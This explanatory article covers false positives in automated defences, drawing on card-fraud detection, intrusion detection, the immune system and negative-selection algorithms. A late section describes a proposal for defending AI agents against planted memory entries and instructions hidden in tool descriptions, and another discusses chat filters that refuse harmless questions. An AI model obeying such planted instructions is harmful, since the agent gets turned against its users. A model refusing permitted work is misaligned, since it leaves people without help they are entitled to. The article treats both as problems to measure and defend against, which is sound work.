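# Preventing defensive AI systems from misclassifying the people they are meant to protect

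## How automated defences classify threats and where errors come from

An automated defence monitors people, machines or transactions, classifies some of them as threats and acts against those. Banks use such systems to stop stolen cards, companies use them to find intruders in their networks, and armies use them to shoot down missiles. Some schools run cameras that look for guns, and AI developers use filters to refuse dangerous requests to their models. Each of these defences is meant to protect certain people and their machines and accounts, which together form its protected population. Each also sometimes acts against that population, as when a bank refuses a customer's own payment or an air-defence battery fires on a friendly aircraft.

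The problem here is harm to the people a defence is meant to protect. Civilians hit by an offensive weapon raise different questions, about who may be targeted and how much harm to bystanders an attack can justify. When a defence harms its own side, nobody has to settle those questions first, because the operator and the victim both wanted the victim kept safe.

Security writers increasingly use the term "defensive AI" for newer automated defences. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, applies it to models that train on large records of normal activity and known attacks, flag deviations from the normal, and try to contain them. Nouri compares them to a digital immune system that responds before humans know anything is wrong. Eric Drexler made a similar comparison in the 1980s when he proposed an immune-like shield against dangerous nanotechnology, and Bill Joy later objected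 that the shield could develop autoimmune problems. The term "defensive AI" has no settled meaning. A glossary from the NHI Management Group, which deals with the security of machine accounts, limits it to AI that helps analysts find and investigate threats faster, and adds that some vendors use it for any security automation.

When a tool only ranks alerts, an error can waste an analyst's afternoon, but a tool that acts on its own can lock out a whole company. Governments want tools that act on their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to contain attackers and would automatically block malicious domains across the country, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*. However, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has warned that the technology is not ready. Martin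 (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's reasoning that an attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems, where a patch that takes down the company's remote access causes the very disruption it was meant to prevent.

### The chain of stages

A defence can be divided into five stages: a model of the protected population, a detector, confirmation, a response, and correction. Card payments go through all five. Suppose a customer from Chicago pays 1,000 dollars for a camera on the second day of a holiday in Lisbon.

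The bank already has a model of what genuine payments look like, built from past records of amounts, shops, places and times. This customer has never paid for anything in Portugal and rarely spends so much at once. These facts make the payment unusual, as a thief's payments tend to be, though they have little to do with theft itself.

In the typical fraud detector that *ARMS* (2020) describes, a machine-learning model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, usually an estimate of the probability of fraud. Hand-written rules then combine the score with facts such as the amount to choose one of three actions: accept, alert or decline. Several rules can apply to the same payment and contradict each other, so the bank also has to rank them. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) puts the limit for the real-time check at a hundred milliseconds, and notes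 that banks tune this check to avoid blocking genuine payments even though some fraud then gets through. A slower detector examines completed payments using more of the card's history.

Confirmation means getting further evidence before doing anything drastic. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which the bank sends the customer an alert, and specialists investigate if the customer doesn't reply. Investigation is slow and expensive, partly because only the ambiguous cases reach the specialists. A customer travelling in Lisbon may have turned their phone off to avoid roaming charges, so the same trip that made the payment look suspicious can also prevent them from answering the alert.

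The next stage is the response, meaning whatever the defence does after a detection. The bank might hold the payment for an hour, decline it, or block the card. If the customer gets the message and answers "yes, that was me", the detector has made an error but caused almost no harm. If the bank blocks the card and the customer has no other way to pay for a hotel, the error has led to a wrongful response, which is one taken against a member of the protected population who posed no threat. Much of the engineering in this field consists of preventing classification errors from leading to wrongful responses.

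Correction includes fixing the individual case and changing the system so that it errs less. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a detector that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Investigators check these alerts, and their findings become training data for the detector. But they only learn about payments that the detector has already flagged. *FAA Framework* (2025) reports that banks therefore also send a random sample of payments to manual review, whatever their score, to find kinds of fraud that the current models miss. Banks discover some missed frauds only when cardholders complain, occasionally weeks later.

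### Two kinds of error

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless person or thing, like the payment in Lisbon, that the detector classifies as a threat. A false negative is a real threat that it classifies as harmless.

For any given detector, there is a tradeoff between missing threats and flagging harmless people. Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Lowering that threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless people, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence or a better way of using the existing evidence.

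Engineers usually describe a detector by two rates. The detection rate is the share of real threats that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. How well a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate works in practice also depends on how common real threats are among the cases it checks.

### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

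That number is the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the detector examines. If the detector just described examines 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats, the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless people | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises 10,098 alarms, and 99 of them concern real threats. Its precision, meaning the share of alarms that concern real threats, is 99 / 10,098, or about 1%. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

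precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When threats are rare, (1 − b) is close to 1 and the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Lowering the false-positive rate therefore improves precision far more than catching more threats does. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that caught all 100 threats would still have a precision of about 1%. For half the alarms to be right, the 99 true alarms must be accompanied by no more than 99 false ones. With 999,900 non-threats, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in this example.

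*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem for computer security. The fallacy is the common habit of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. If a detector flagged all of these records and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

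Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Some were anomaly detectors, which treat anything unusual as suspect, and others were signature detectors, which look for known attacks described in advance. The anomaly detectors all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature detectors came close to the target. These results are a quarter of a century old and are a poor guide to current products. Axelsson also conceded that the assumed number of intrusions was a guess, but the arithmetic still holds. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more harmless records to examine and there is no reason for intrusions to increase at the same pace.

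Low precision can also make the people who handle alarms stop trusting them. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, and drew instead on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Too many false positives can therefore lead to false negatives as well, because operators may ignore the alarm for a real intruder.

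Real base rates for card fraud can be as low as the 1 in 10,000 in the example. About 0.01% of card payments in Cyprus in 2024 were fraudulent, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Across the European Economic Area, fraud made up 0.033% of the value, rather than the number, of card payments that year, according to the European Central Bank (ECB).

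The base rate also depends on where the detector is used. In a press release, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reported that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient of the payment was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong checks on the payer's identity. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 payments is fraudulent in one stream and 17 in 10,000 are in another. A detector that catches 99% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones would have a precision of about 1% on the first stream and about 14% on the second. A precision figure measured in one place may therefore be badly wrong in another.

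Precision measures the share of alarms that are correct, but someone in the protected population may care more about how often the defence will flag them personally. This depends on the false-positive rate and on how many times the detector examines them. Someone who makes 300 card payments a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm that year. If the chance per payment is 0.01%, the yearly chance is about 3%. Real false alarms are not independent, and frequent travellers probably get far more than their share.

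### When a response is worth its risk

A defence shouldn't ignore alarms just because their precision is low. Whether to act on them depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma: acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting before responding.

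Let p be the probability that a particular case is a real threat, given all the evidence. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful response and C_FN the cost of a missed threat, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing and that the response works. Responding does harm only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Responding is the better choice when

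(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging for p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This is a simple case of the principle in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Under this principle, it can be best to treat a case as a threat even when it probably isn't one. Elkan gives the example of refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

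The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The figures in this table are invented. The first two rows use arbitrary units, and the last two count deaths.

| Response | C_FP | C_FN | Respond if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a payment for an hour | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Block the card | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| Fire a missile at an aircraft that may be an airliner with 200 aboard, or an attacker who would kill 20 | 200 | 20 | 91% |
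| The same, but the attacker would kill 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 9% |

A 1% chance that an alarm is right is enough to justify delaying a payment, but far too low to justify blocking the card. For firing the missile, the threshold rises to 91%. But if the operators believe that a missed attack would be catastrophic, as in the last row, then under the same rule they should fire even when the aircraft is ten times as likely to be an airliner as an attacker. A severe response therefore does not guarantee a cautious threshold, and exaggerating the threat lowers it.

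In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a genuine one loses 20 dollars because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. Because correct decisions also have value, the cost of each error is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one. For the 1,000-dollar camera, C_FP is 20 + 20 = 40 dollars and C_FN is 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 dollars, which puts the threshold at just under 4%. For a 50-dollar payment, the threshold is 23%. Among camera-sized payments right at the threshold, about 96 of every 100 refusals fall on honest customers, even though the bank is acting rationally by its own accounts.

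The formula is sound, but it protects people only to the extent that it counts their losses, and here the costs come from the bank's own accounts. The 20 dollars is what an annoyed customer costs the bank, and the calculation leaves out the harm to a traveller whose only card is refused. Relying on the bank's accounts can also cause the opposite error. The EBA reports that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, so a bank that counted only its own losses would set C_FN too low and let too much fraud through.

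The other input, p, is also easy to get wrong. Because fraud is so rare, developers often train detectors on data with an artificially high share of fraud. Elkan shows how to convert the resulting scores back into true probabilities, which can be far lower. Suppose half the training examples were fraudulent, but only 1 in 10,000 real payments is. A payment that scores 99% then has about a 1% chance of being fraudulent. An operator who treats the raw score as a probability and uses it in the rule will block the card, or take harsher action, on evidence that justifies only a short delay.

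### The immune system in brief

The human immune system, which biologists have studied for more than a century, can also misclassify what it is meant to protect. It has two arms. The innate arm includes barriers such as the skin and cells such as macrophages, which swallow microbes. These cells recognise microbes with receptors encoded in the genome. The receptors bind to features that many microbes share and healthy human cells mostly lack, such as parts of the bacterial cell wall, and they work within minutes or hours. This form of recognition is similar to signature detection in engineered systems.

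The adaptive arm is slower, taking days to respond to a new infection. It relies mainly on B cells, which make antibodies, and T cells, which can kill infected cells or direct other cells to attack. Microbes evolve much faster than humans do, and a genome with some 20,000 protein-coding genes cannot encode a separate receptor for every microbe. Instead, each developing B or T cell assembles its own receptor by cutting and joining gene segments largely at random. This produces many millions of different receptors, nearly all of them useless at any given moment. When one happens to fit a microbe, its cell multiplies, and some of the cell's descendants persist for years as a memory of the infection.

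This randomness lets the body recognise viruses that no human has ever encountered, but it also creates a constant risk that the body will attack itself. A T cell's receptor recognises short fragments of protein that other cells display on their surfaces. Cells always display fragments of their own proteins, alongside those of any virus inside them, and nothing on a fragment shows where it came from. Because the receptor is generated at random, it may fit a protein fragment from the pancreas as readily as one from influenza. The body also keeps producing new T cells with new random receptors, so it can never finish checking them.

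Immunologists call the body's own components "self" and everything else "nonself". Tolerance is the immune system's learned or enforced failure to attack a given target. NIGMS's *How Can the Immune System Go Awry?* (2024) explains that white blood cells go through a kind of training on self as they develop. Part of that training is negative selection, which deletes cells that react to self before they enter circulation. When the training fails, the immune system can attack the body's own tissue, which is called autoimmunity. In type 1 diabetes, it attacks the pancreas, which makes insulin, so the patient has to inject insulin to keep blood sugar within a safe range.

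The other disorders that NIGMS describes also correspond to failures in the chain of stages. An allergy is a false positive about a harmless outsider, such as pollen. Immunodeficiency is a false negative, because it leaves real infections unopposed. Sepsis can begin with the correct detection of an infection, but the response does damage when inflammation spreads out of control and cuts blood flow to the patient's own organs.

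## Testing detectors against harmless examples before release

One way to keep a detector from attacking the population it protects is to test it on known harmless cases before release and discard it if it reacts. The body tests its T cells this way in the thymus, a process called negative selection. Computer scientists copied the procedure in the 1990s, and a 2026 proposal would apply it to the defences of AI agents.

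### How the thymus tests T cells

As T cells develop in the thymus, other cells there display fragments of the body's own proteins, and a T cell that reacts to one of these fragments usually dies. The test requires no information about microbes. If it were complete, every T cell that passed would ignore the body's own proteins.

*How does the immune system learn to distinguish between good and evil?* describes the classic evidence, which comes from mice genetically engineered so that all their T cells carried the same receptor. That receptor recognises a protein fragment that only males make. In males, almost all the developing T cells died in the thymus. This did not happen in females, which lack the fragment. Results like these persuaded most immunologists that the thymus removes nearly all self-reactive T cells. However, *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor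 Repertoire* (Sodi, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) points out that any one kind of T cell is far rarer in a normal animal than in these mice, so the experiment may exaggerate how thorough the removal is.

In *Clonal Deletion Prunes, but does not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) counted self-reactive killer T cells in the blood of healthy people. They made fluorescent clusters of molecules that displayed one chosen protein fragment and stuck to T cells that recognised it. For fragments of viruses that the donors had almost certainly never encountered, such as HIV and avian influenza, between one in 100,000 and one in a million killer T cells matched. Fragments of human proteins gave similar numbers in most donors.

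The researchers also looked at SMCY, a protein encoded on the Y chromosome, which is self for men and foreign for women. On average, one killer T cell in 200,000 recognised it in nine men, against one in 68,000 in seven women. Deletion had therefore removed only about two thirds of these cells in the men, and an average man still has around a million of them. (The researchers left out an eighth woman, who had recently given birth to a son and had one such cell in 350, probably because the pregnancy had exposed her to the protein.)

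These cells can do harm. Once grown in the laboratory, the men's cells killed male target cells about as well as the women's cells did. But cells taken straight from men's blood multiplied poorly when exposed to the fragment, and only a stronger stimulus overcame this, so something other than deletion was restraining them. That restraint may weaken in disease. Five people with type 1 diabetes had 2.7 times as many T cells specific for a precursor of insulin as five healthy people did. The groups were tiny, and the comparison can't show whether the extra cells helped cause the disease or multiplied because of it.

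Deletion is incomplete largely because no T cell is tested against every fragment of the body's own proteins. Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020), in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?*, cite estimates that each T cell encounters between 1,000 and 100,000 of these fragments in the thymus, at most a tenth of the total. Sodi and colleagues report a theoretical argument that the share may be only 1–5% in humans. A T cell has limited time in the thymus and moves through it at random, and each cell it encounters displays only some of the body's proteins. The AIRE gene makes thymus cells produce proteins that normally occur only in other organs, which widens the sample but doesn't make it complete.

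A more thorough test might also do harm. Yu and colleagues suggest that deleting every self-reactive T cell would leave gaps that microbes could exploit. To look for such gaps, they varied one amino acid, a building block of proteins, in a fragment of the hepatitis C virus. In a group of blood donors, they found T cells for all 20 possible versions, including one that other researchers had reported as a blind spot. *Cross-Reactivity of TCR Repertoire* argues that evolution favored having no gaps over preventing all autoimmune disease, which it says affects about 1% of people. Under the cost rule for responses, this would mean that missed infections have done more harm than occasional attacks on self. The counts fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the thymus lacked the time to delete more self-reactive cells.

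Manjili (2022) argues in *The adaptation model of immunity* that the thymus deletes T cells for being defective and unable to survive stimulation, rather than for being self-reactive, which is the usual explanation. Manjili notes that the thymus shrinks in old age and in sepsis, which should let more self-reactive cells escape, yet the result is a shortage of working T cells rather than autoimmunity. The male–female difference in SMCY-specific cells doesn't show which explanation is right, because a defective cell would also have to meet its fragment before dying. Under either explanation, the thymus releases many T cells that can recognise the body.

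### The negative selection algorithm

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned the thymus's test into a way of noticing when a virus has altered a computer file. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Self is the original file, and nonself is anything else. The algorithm works as follows:

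1. Cut the protected data into strings of equal length.
2. Generate a random string of that length as a candidate detector.
3. Compare the candidate with every protected string. Discard it if it matches any of them, and otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough detectors.
5. From then on, keep comparing the data with the detectors. No detector matched the original data, so any match means that something has changed.

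The data must be clean at the start, or the detectors will treat an existing virus as self. The algorithm also needs a loose definition of a match, because two random strings of any useful length are almost never identical. Forrest and colleagues count two strings as matching if they agree in at least r consecutive positions.

Suppose the protected strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2. The candidate 1000 fails because its last three digits match those of 0000, and 1100 fails because its last two do. The candidate 1101 doesn't match any protected string in two neighbouring positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0001, the last two digits will match those of 1101, and the detector will raise an alarm.

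The cost of the method depends on how many candidates fail. Let P_M be the probability that two random strings match, N_S the number of protected strings, and P_f the acceptable probability of missing a random change. A candidate survives one comparison with probability 1 − P_M, so it survives all of them with probability (1 − P_M)^N_S. The number of detectors needed is about −ln(P_f) / P_M. Dividing this by the survival probability gives the number of candidates:

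candidates = −ln(P_f) / (P_M × (1 − P_M)^N_S)

Forrest and colleagues checked the formula with random 32-bit strings and r = 8, for which P_M is about 0.05. They used 46 detectors, which should miss about one change in ten.

| Protected strings | Candidates predicted | Candidates needed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 69 |
| 32 | 239 | 240 |
| 64 | 1,243 | 1,253 |
| 96 | 6,458 | 6,618 |
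| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 |

The number of detectors stays at 46 throughout, but the number of candidates doubles with every 13 or 14 extra strings. The last row covers only 512 bytes of data, yet only about one candidate in 730 survives. For four kilobytes, or 1,000 strings, the formula gives about 10^24 candidates.

Real files are easier to protect because their contents are repetitive. In one test on a small program of 655 strings, with r = 9, it took about 7,300 candidates to get ten detectors, whereas the formula for random data predicts roughly 100 million. Those ten detectors caught an infection by a simple virus in all 100 trials.

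A stricter matching rule also slows the growth in candidates needed. If P_M equals 1 / N_S, matches become rarer as self grows, and about a third of candidates survive however large self is. Protecting a million strings then takes about 6 million candidates. But each detector now recognises only a millionth of all possible strings, so the defence needs 2.3 million detectors instead of 46.

*An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* (D'haeseleer, 1996) describes algorithms that construct valid detectors without generating and rejecting random ones. Their running time grows linearly with the size of self. The paper also derives a minimum number of detectors. A perfect set would need to contain as much information as self, because self could be reconstructed by checking which strings the set does not flag. The set can be smaller if some misses are acceptable. For a million bits of data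 in 31,250 strings, a set that misses 10% of nonself strings needs at least 3,245 detectors, and one that misses 1% needs at least 6,489.

### Threats that no permitted detector can catch

Some nonself strings are undetectable however many candidate detectors the algorithm tries. In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, Hofmeyr and Forrest call a nonself string a hole if every possible detector that matches it also matches something in self. D'haeseleer proved that holes exist for a large class of matching rules.

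The four-digit example has four holes, 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010, which are nonself strings that no detector can catch without also matching self. For example, a detector for 1000 would have to start with 10, have 00 in the middle or end with 00. Any detector that starts with 10 also matches 1011, and the others all match 0000. The only four-digit string that passes the test is 1101, which catches the other eight of the twelve nonself strings. Each piece of a hole either also occurs in self or can't be in a detector unless the detector also contains a piece of self.

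Requiring that detectors never match the harmless sample leaves holes, which are patterns outside the sample that no permitted detector can match. A clever attacker will look for these holes, and microbes evolve towards them because the ones that the immune system misses survive. Giving every computer its own random detectors doesn't help, since all detector sets that use the same matching rule and the same harmless sample share these holes.

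Hofmeyr and Forrest therefore have each computer rearrange the digits in its own way before matching. If a second computer in the example swaps the two middle digits of every string, its only valid detector is 1010, which catches 1000 and 0110, closing two of the four holes. Neither computer raises an alarm about self. The researchers compare this to MHC molecules, which display protein fragments to T cells and vary from person to person. A virus whose fragments are not displayed in one person may be visible in another. In their network experiments, rearrangement improved detection of nonself strings resembling self by up to a factor of three.

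### LISYS, a network detector

Hofmeyr and Forrest built LISYS to detect intruders on a computer network, where self, the set of connections that normally occur, keeps changing. They developed it with data from 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. LISYS monitors only which computers connect to which, not the content of their messages. It encodes each new connection as a 49-bit string containing the addresses of the two computers and the service they are using, such as email.

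The researchers recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days. They removed traffic to web and file servers, because these servers constantly communicate with new computers and so have no stable pattern of normal connections. The remaining 1.5 million connections contained only 3,900 different strings.

Each computer runs 100 detectors, and a detector matches a connection if 12 neighbouring bits agree. New detectors spend four days on probation, and LISYS deletes any that match anything in that time. Unlike the 1994 method, this requires no clean copy of self, but it assumes that normal connections are frequent and attacks are rare. If an attack is under way during the probation, LISYS will delete the detectors that could have caught it. To limit the damage, it replaces ordinary detectors after two weeks on average, so new ones are always learning from current traffic.

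Four days of traffic won't include every normal connection, so some detectors that react to normal ones still pass. LISYS handles these with two further mechanisms. The first is an activation threshold, which lets a detector raise an alarm only after ten matches. The count falls by about one a day, so it takes a burst of odd connections to set off the alarm. If several detectors on the same computer start matching at once, LISYS temporarily lowers the threshold there, which helps it detect an attack coming from many places.

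The second mechanism is human confirmation. Each alarm goes to an operator, who has a day to confirm it. A confirmed detector may become a memory detector, which lasts much longer and needs only one match to raise an alarm. If the operator doesn't reply, LISYS deletes the detector. The operator can therefore ignore a false alarm, and doing so prevents similar ones. However, LISYS can't distinguish a deliberate decision not to confirm from an absence, so if the operator takes a day off, it deletes detectors that were right.

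Hofmeyr and Forrest tested LISYS in simulations that each began with 30 days of normal traffic and then replayed seven real incidents, mostly attempts to probe the network for weaknesses. LISYS detected all seven and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. Specialists at the time considered fewer than ten a day very low. *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security* (Hofmeyr, 1999) reports false-alarm rates below one a day, with at most five kilobytes of memory per computer.

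The network handled about 25,000 connections a day, so 1.76 false alarms a day is about 7 per 100,000 connections. Even at that rate, most alarms could be false. If the network had one intrusion a week and each raised one alarm, about one alarm in 13 would be real.

The researchers also varied the mechanisms to see how much each contributed.

| Change to LISYS | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|
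| Shorten the probation from four days to half a day | Rise from 1.7 to 15 a day |
| Raise the activation threshold from one match to ten | Fall by a factor of nearly ten |
| Add human confirmation | Fall by a factor of three |

Testing before release was thus essential, but so were the restraints that came afterwards, much as in the immune system.

The low false-alarm rate was measured on simulated normal traffic drawn at random from the same 3,900 strings the researchers had recorded, so the test included none of the new habits that can cause false alarms with real users. LISYS also achieved its rate partly by ignoring web and file-server traffic, so it would miss any attack there. Patient attackers can also stay below the activation threshold by making fewer than ten suspicious connections or spreading them over weeks.

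Later critics doubted that negative selection could handle larger problems. Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley, who also worked on artificial immune systems for network security, objected that generating the detectors took too much computing time and that detectors were not guaranteed to be useful once they reached other computers. Thomas Stibor raised similar doubts about scaling. The formula for candidates shows why scaling is difficult, since a loose matching rule makes nearly every candidate fail and a strict one requires an enormous number of detectors.

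Faster methods answer part of this objection. D'haeseleer's algorithms already avoided the exponential search under one matching rule, and Wortel and colleagues use data compression to simulate billions of detectors. But faster generation does not remove holes or ensure that a detector that ignores the harmless cases in a sample will also ignore those outside it.

### Learning from an incomplete sample

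Wortel and colleagues examined that question with a model that learns to tolerate English. They used all of the nearly 400 million possible six-character strings of letters and spaces as detectors. A detector reacts to another string if at least three neighbouring characters match. They took fewer than 1,000 six-character strings from *Moby Dick* and deleted every detector that reacted to any of them. They then tested the surviving detectors on new strings, half in English and half in Xhosa, a South African language.

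Before the deletions, equal numbers of detectors reacted to the two languages. Afterwards, more reacted to Xhosa than to English, even though none of the English test strings had been in the sample. 500 training strings, about a page of text, were enough to produce a clear difference. The model treated unseen strings from the Bible much like unseen strings from *Moby Dick*, so it hadn't merely learned one book.

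Suppose the sample contains "n_the_", where the underscores stand for spaces. The model deletes the detector "zqthek" because it has "the" in the same position. That detector would also have matched "f_then", which is not in the sample, so deleting it makes the model slightly less likely to flag any English string with "the" in that position. Most detectors for Xhosa strings remain because Xhosa strings contain different letter combinations.

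This depends on cross-reactivity, meaning that each detector reacts to several similar strings. If a detector must match all six characters, deleting it protects only the exact string in the sample, not unseen English. If one matching character is enough, nearly every detector reacts to both languages, so the deletions also remove detectors for Xhosa and can leave no detectors at all. The deletions protect unseen English and still leave detectors for Xhosa only when the detectors have intermediate breadth.

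The two classes must also differ. Wortel and colleagues measured this by linking strings that shared enough detectors and calculating what proportion of each string's neighbours were in the same language. The average was 81% for English and Xhosa, and 50% for two random halves of the same English text, the level expected by chance. Across the languages they tested, the model's success rose almost linearly with this proportion.

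The researchers then replaced the languages with protein fragments, drawing the self fragments from human proteins and the nonself fragments from HIV, Ebola, malaria and several other pathogens. They required four neighbouring amino acids to match, which made each simulated receptor react to about one fragment in 55,000. This is close to an experimental estimate of one in 30,000 for real T cells.

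Human and foreign fragments were harder to tell apart by the neighbour measure than modern and medieval English. Most HIV fragments had many human neighbours, and none had another HIV fragment as a neighbour. HIV fragments lack features that mark them as viral the way letter combinations mark a word as Xhosa. When the model deleted receptors using a random sample of human fragments, the remaining receptors showed only a slight bias toward HIV, even when the sample was very large. Results for the other pathogens were similarly weak.

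A random sample of human fragments is inefficient because many fragments belong to large clusters of similar ones, and any member of a cluster deletes much the same receptors. The sample includes several members of the same cluster and misses many unusual fragments. Wortel and colleagues computed samples that would delete as many different self-reactive receptors as possible, and the surviving receptors distinguished HIV from unseen human fragments much better than after random sampling. The thymus can't do such a calculation, but a simple preference for fragments with rare amino acids also worked well, for HIV and for every other pathogen in the study.

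Using a varied sample helped even when the "foreign" fragments were human ones that the researchers had set aside at random, so that no real difference existed. This is probably because a varied sample includes the unusual fragments, and the fragments left out mostly resemble something in it. Choosing the sample this way therefore makes unseen human fragments safer, whatever the threat looks like.

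Nobody has tested the theory in animals. A test would require controlling which fragments the thymus displays and comparing a varied set with a repetitive one, which isn't yet possible. Researchers also don't know whether the real thymus prefers unusual fragments. Wortel and colleagues conclude that deletion in the thymus can't reliably separate self from foreign on its own, but that it gives the later restraints a better starting point.

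The result suggests that engineers should choose harmless test cases for variety. If a bank tests fraud rules on 100,000 supermarket payments, those payments will mostly expose the same bad rules. A few hundred unusual but genuine payments, such as a camera bought on holiday, may expose bad rules that the supermarket payments missed. But a varied sample contains a far higher share of unusual payments than the bank normally handles, so it can't be used to estimate how often a rule will wrongly flag genuine payments. For that estimate, the bank also needs a random sample of real payments.

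### Testing the defences of AI agents

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks using software tools. An attacker may try to take over an agent by planting false entries in its memory or hiding instructions in a tool's description. Under the proposal, the agent would look for signs of such attacks in its own records and develop countermeasures, which the paper calls vaccines. A vaccine might be a new rule about which tools the agent may use, or a small adjustment to the language model.

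Each vaccine would first go through a "Thymus Simulator", which generates examples of harmless agent behaviour and counts how many the vaccine blocks. The proposal calls the result the autoimmunity rate:

autoimmunity rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions tested

The system rejects a vaccine if its false-positive rate on a collection of harmless examples exceeds a limit, which Shen and colleagues say is typically 0.01 to 0.05. It also rejects a vaccine that makes the agent's reasoning noticeably less consistent with the agent's goal. The system puts vaccines that pass into use and sends them to other agents. The collection of harmless examples grows as the agent gains experience.

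A limit of 1–5% allows 100 to 500 wrongful blocks in every 10,000 harmless actions. Agents often take many actions to complete one task. If a task takes 100 harmless actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, about 63% of tasks will have at least one wrongful block. At 5%, more than 99% will. Most blocks would also be mistakes if attacks were rare. If one action in 1,000 were malicious and the vaccine caught 99% of malicious actions, about 9% of blocks would be correct at a 1% wrongful block rate and about 2% at a 5% rate.

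The limit may therefore be tolerable for a vaccine that asks the user to confirm an action, but it is far too loose for one that silently stops the agent's work. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that catching more attacks risks blocking more harmless actions, and say that good methods for setting the limit don't yet exist. They have not run large-scale experiments to measure the autoimmunity rate, so they propose a design for the test but have no evidence yet of how well it works.

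A stricter limit would also need a larger test. If a vaccine blocks none of 300 randomly chosen harmless actions, the developer can be about 95% confident that it blocks fewer than 1% of harmless actions overall. Reaching the same confidence for a 0.01% limit takes about 30,000 harmless actions without a block. Both figures assume that the test actions are a fair sample of what agents do, and examples from a simulator may not be.

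The same measurement applies to the safety filters of chat models, where the error is refusing to answer a harmless question. Developers can test for this by asking questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and counting the refusals. These questions help expose filters that react to words like "kill" regardless of their meaning. But they are deliberately difficult, so a model that refuses 10% of them may refuse far fewer than 10% of the harmless questions people actually ask.

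## Groups missing from the tests, and populations that change

Cells in the thymus make thousands of proteins, such as insulin, that otherwise occur only in particular organs, according to *Lymphopenia-Induced Proliferation in Aire-Deficient Mice Helps to Explain Their Autoimmunity*. The AIRE gene switches on many of these proteins. If it fails, the thymus no longer tests T cells against those proteins, and T cells that react to them pass.

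People born without a working AIRE gene develop a rare disease, autoimmune polyendocrine syndrome type 1. According to *The Many Faces of Aire in Central Tolerance*, it usually starts in childhood with a persistent fungal infection, and immune cells later invade the glands that make hormones, typically the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, and the adrenal glands. Autoimmunity may also cause the fungal infection, because patients make antibodies against two of the signalling proteins that help the body fight fungi.

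Experiments in mice support this explanation. *Autoimmune Polyendocrinopathy-Candidiasis-Ectodermal Dystrophy* reports that T cells transferred from mice without AIRE attacked the recipients' organs. But AIRE also helps the thymus produce regulatory T cells, which suppress other immune cells, so losing AIRE removes a restraint as well as part of the test. Researchers haven't fully explained what activates the escaped T cells, or why the disease differs so much between mice and people.

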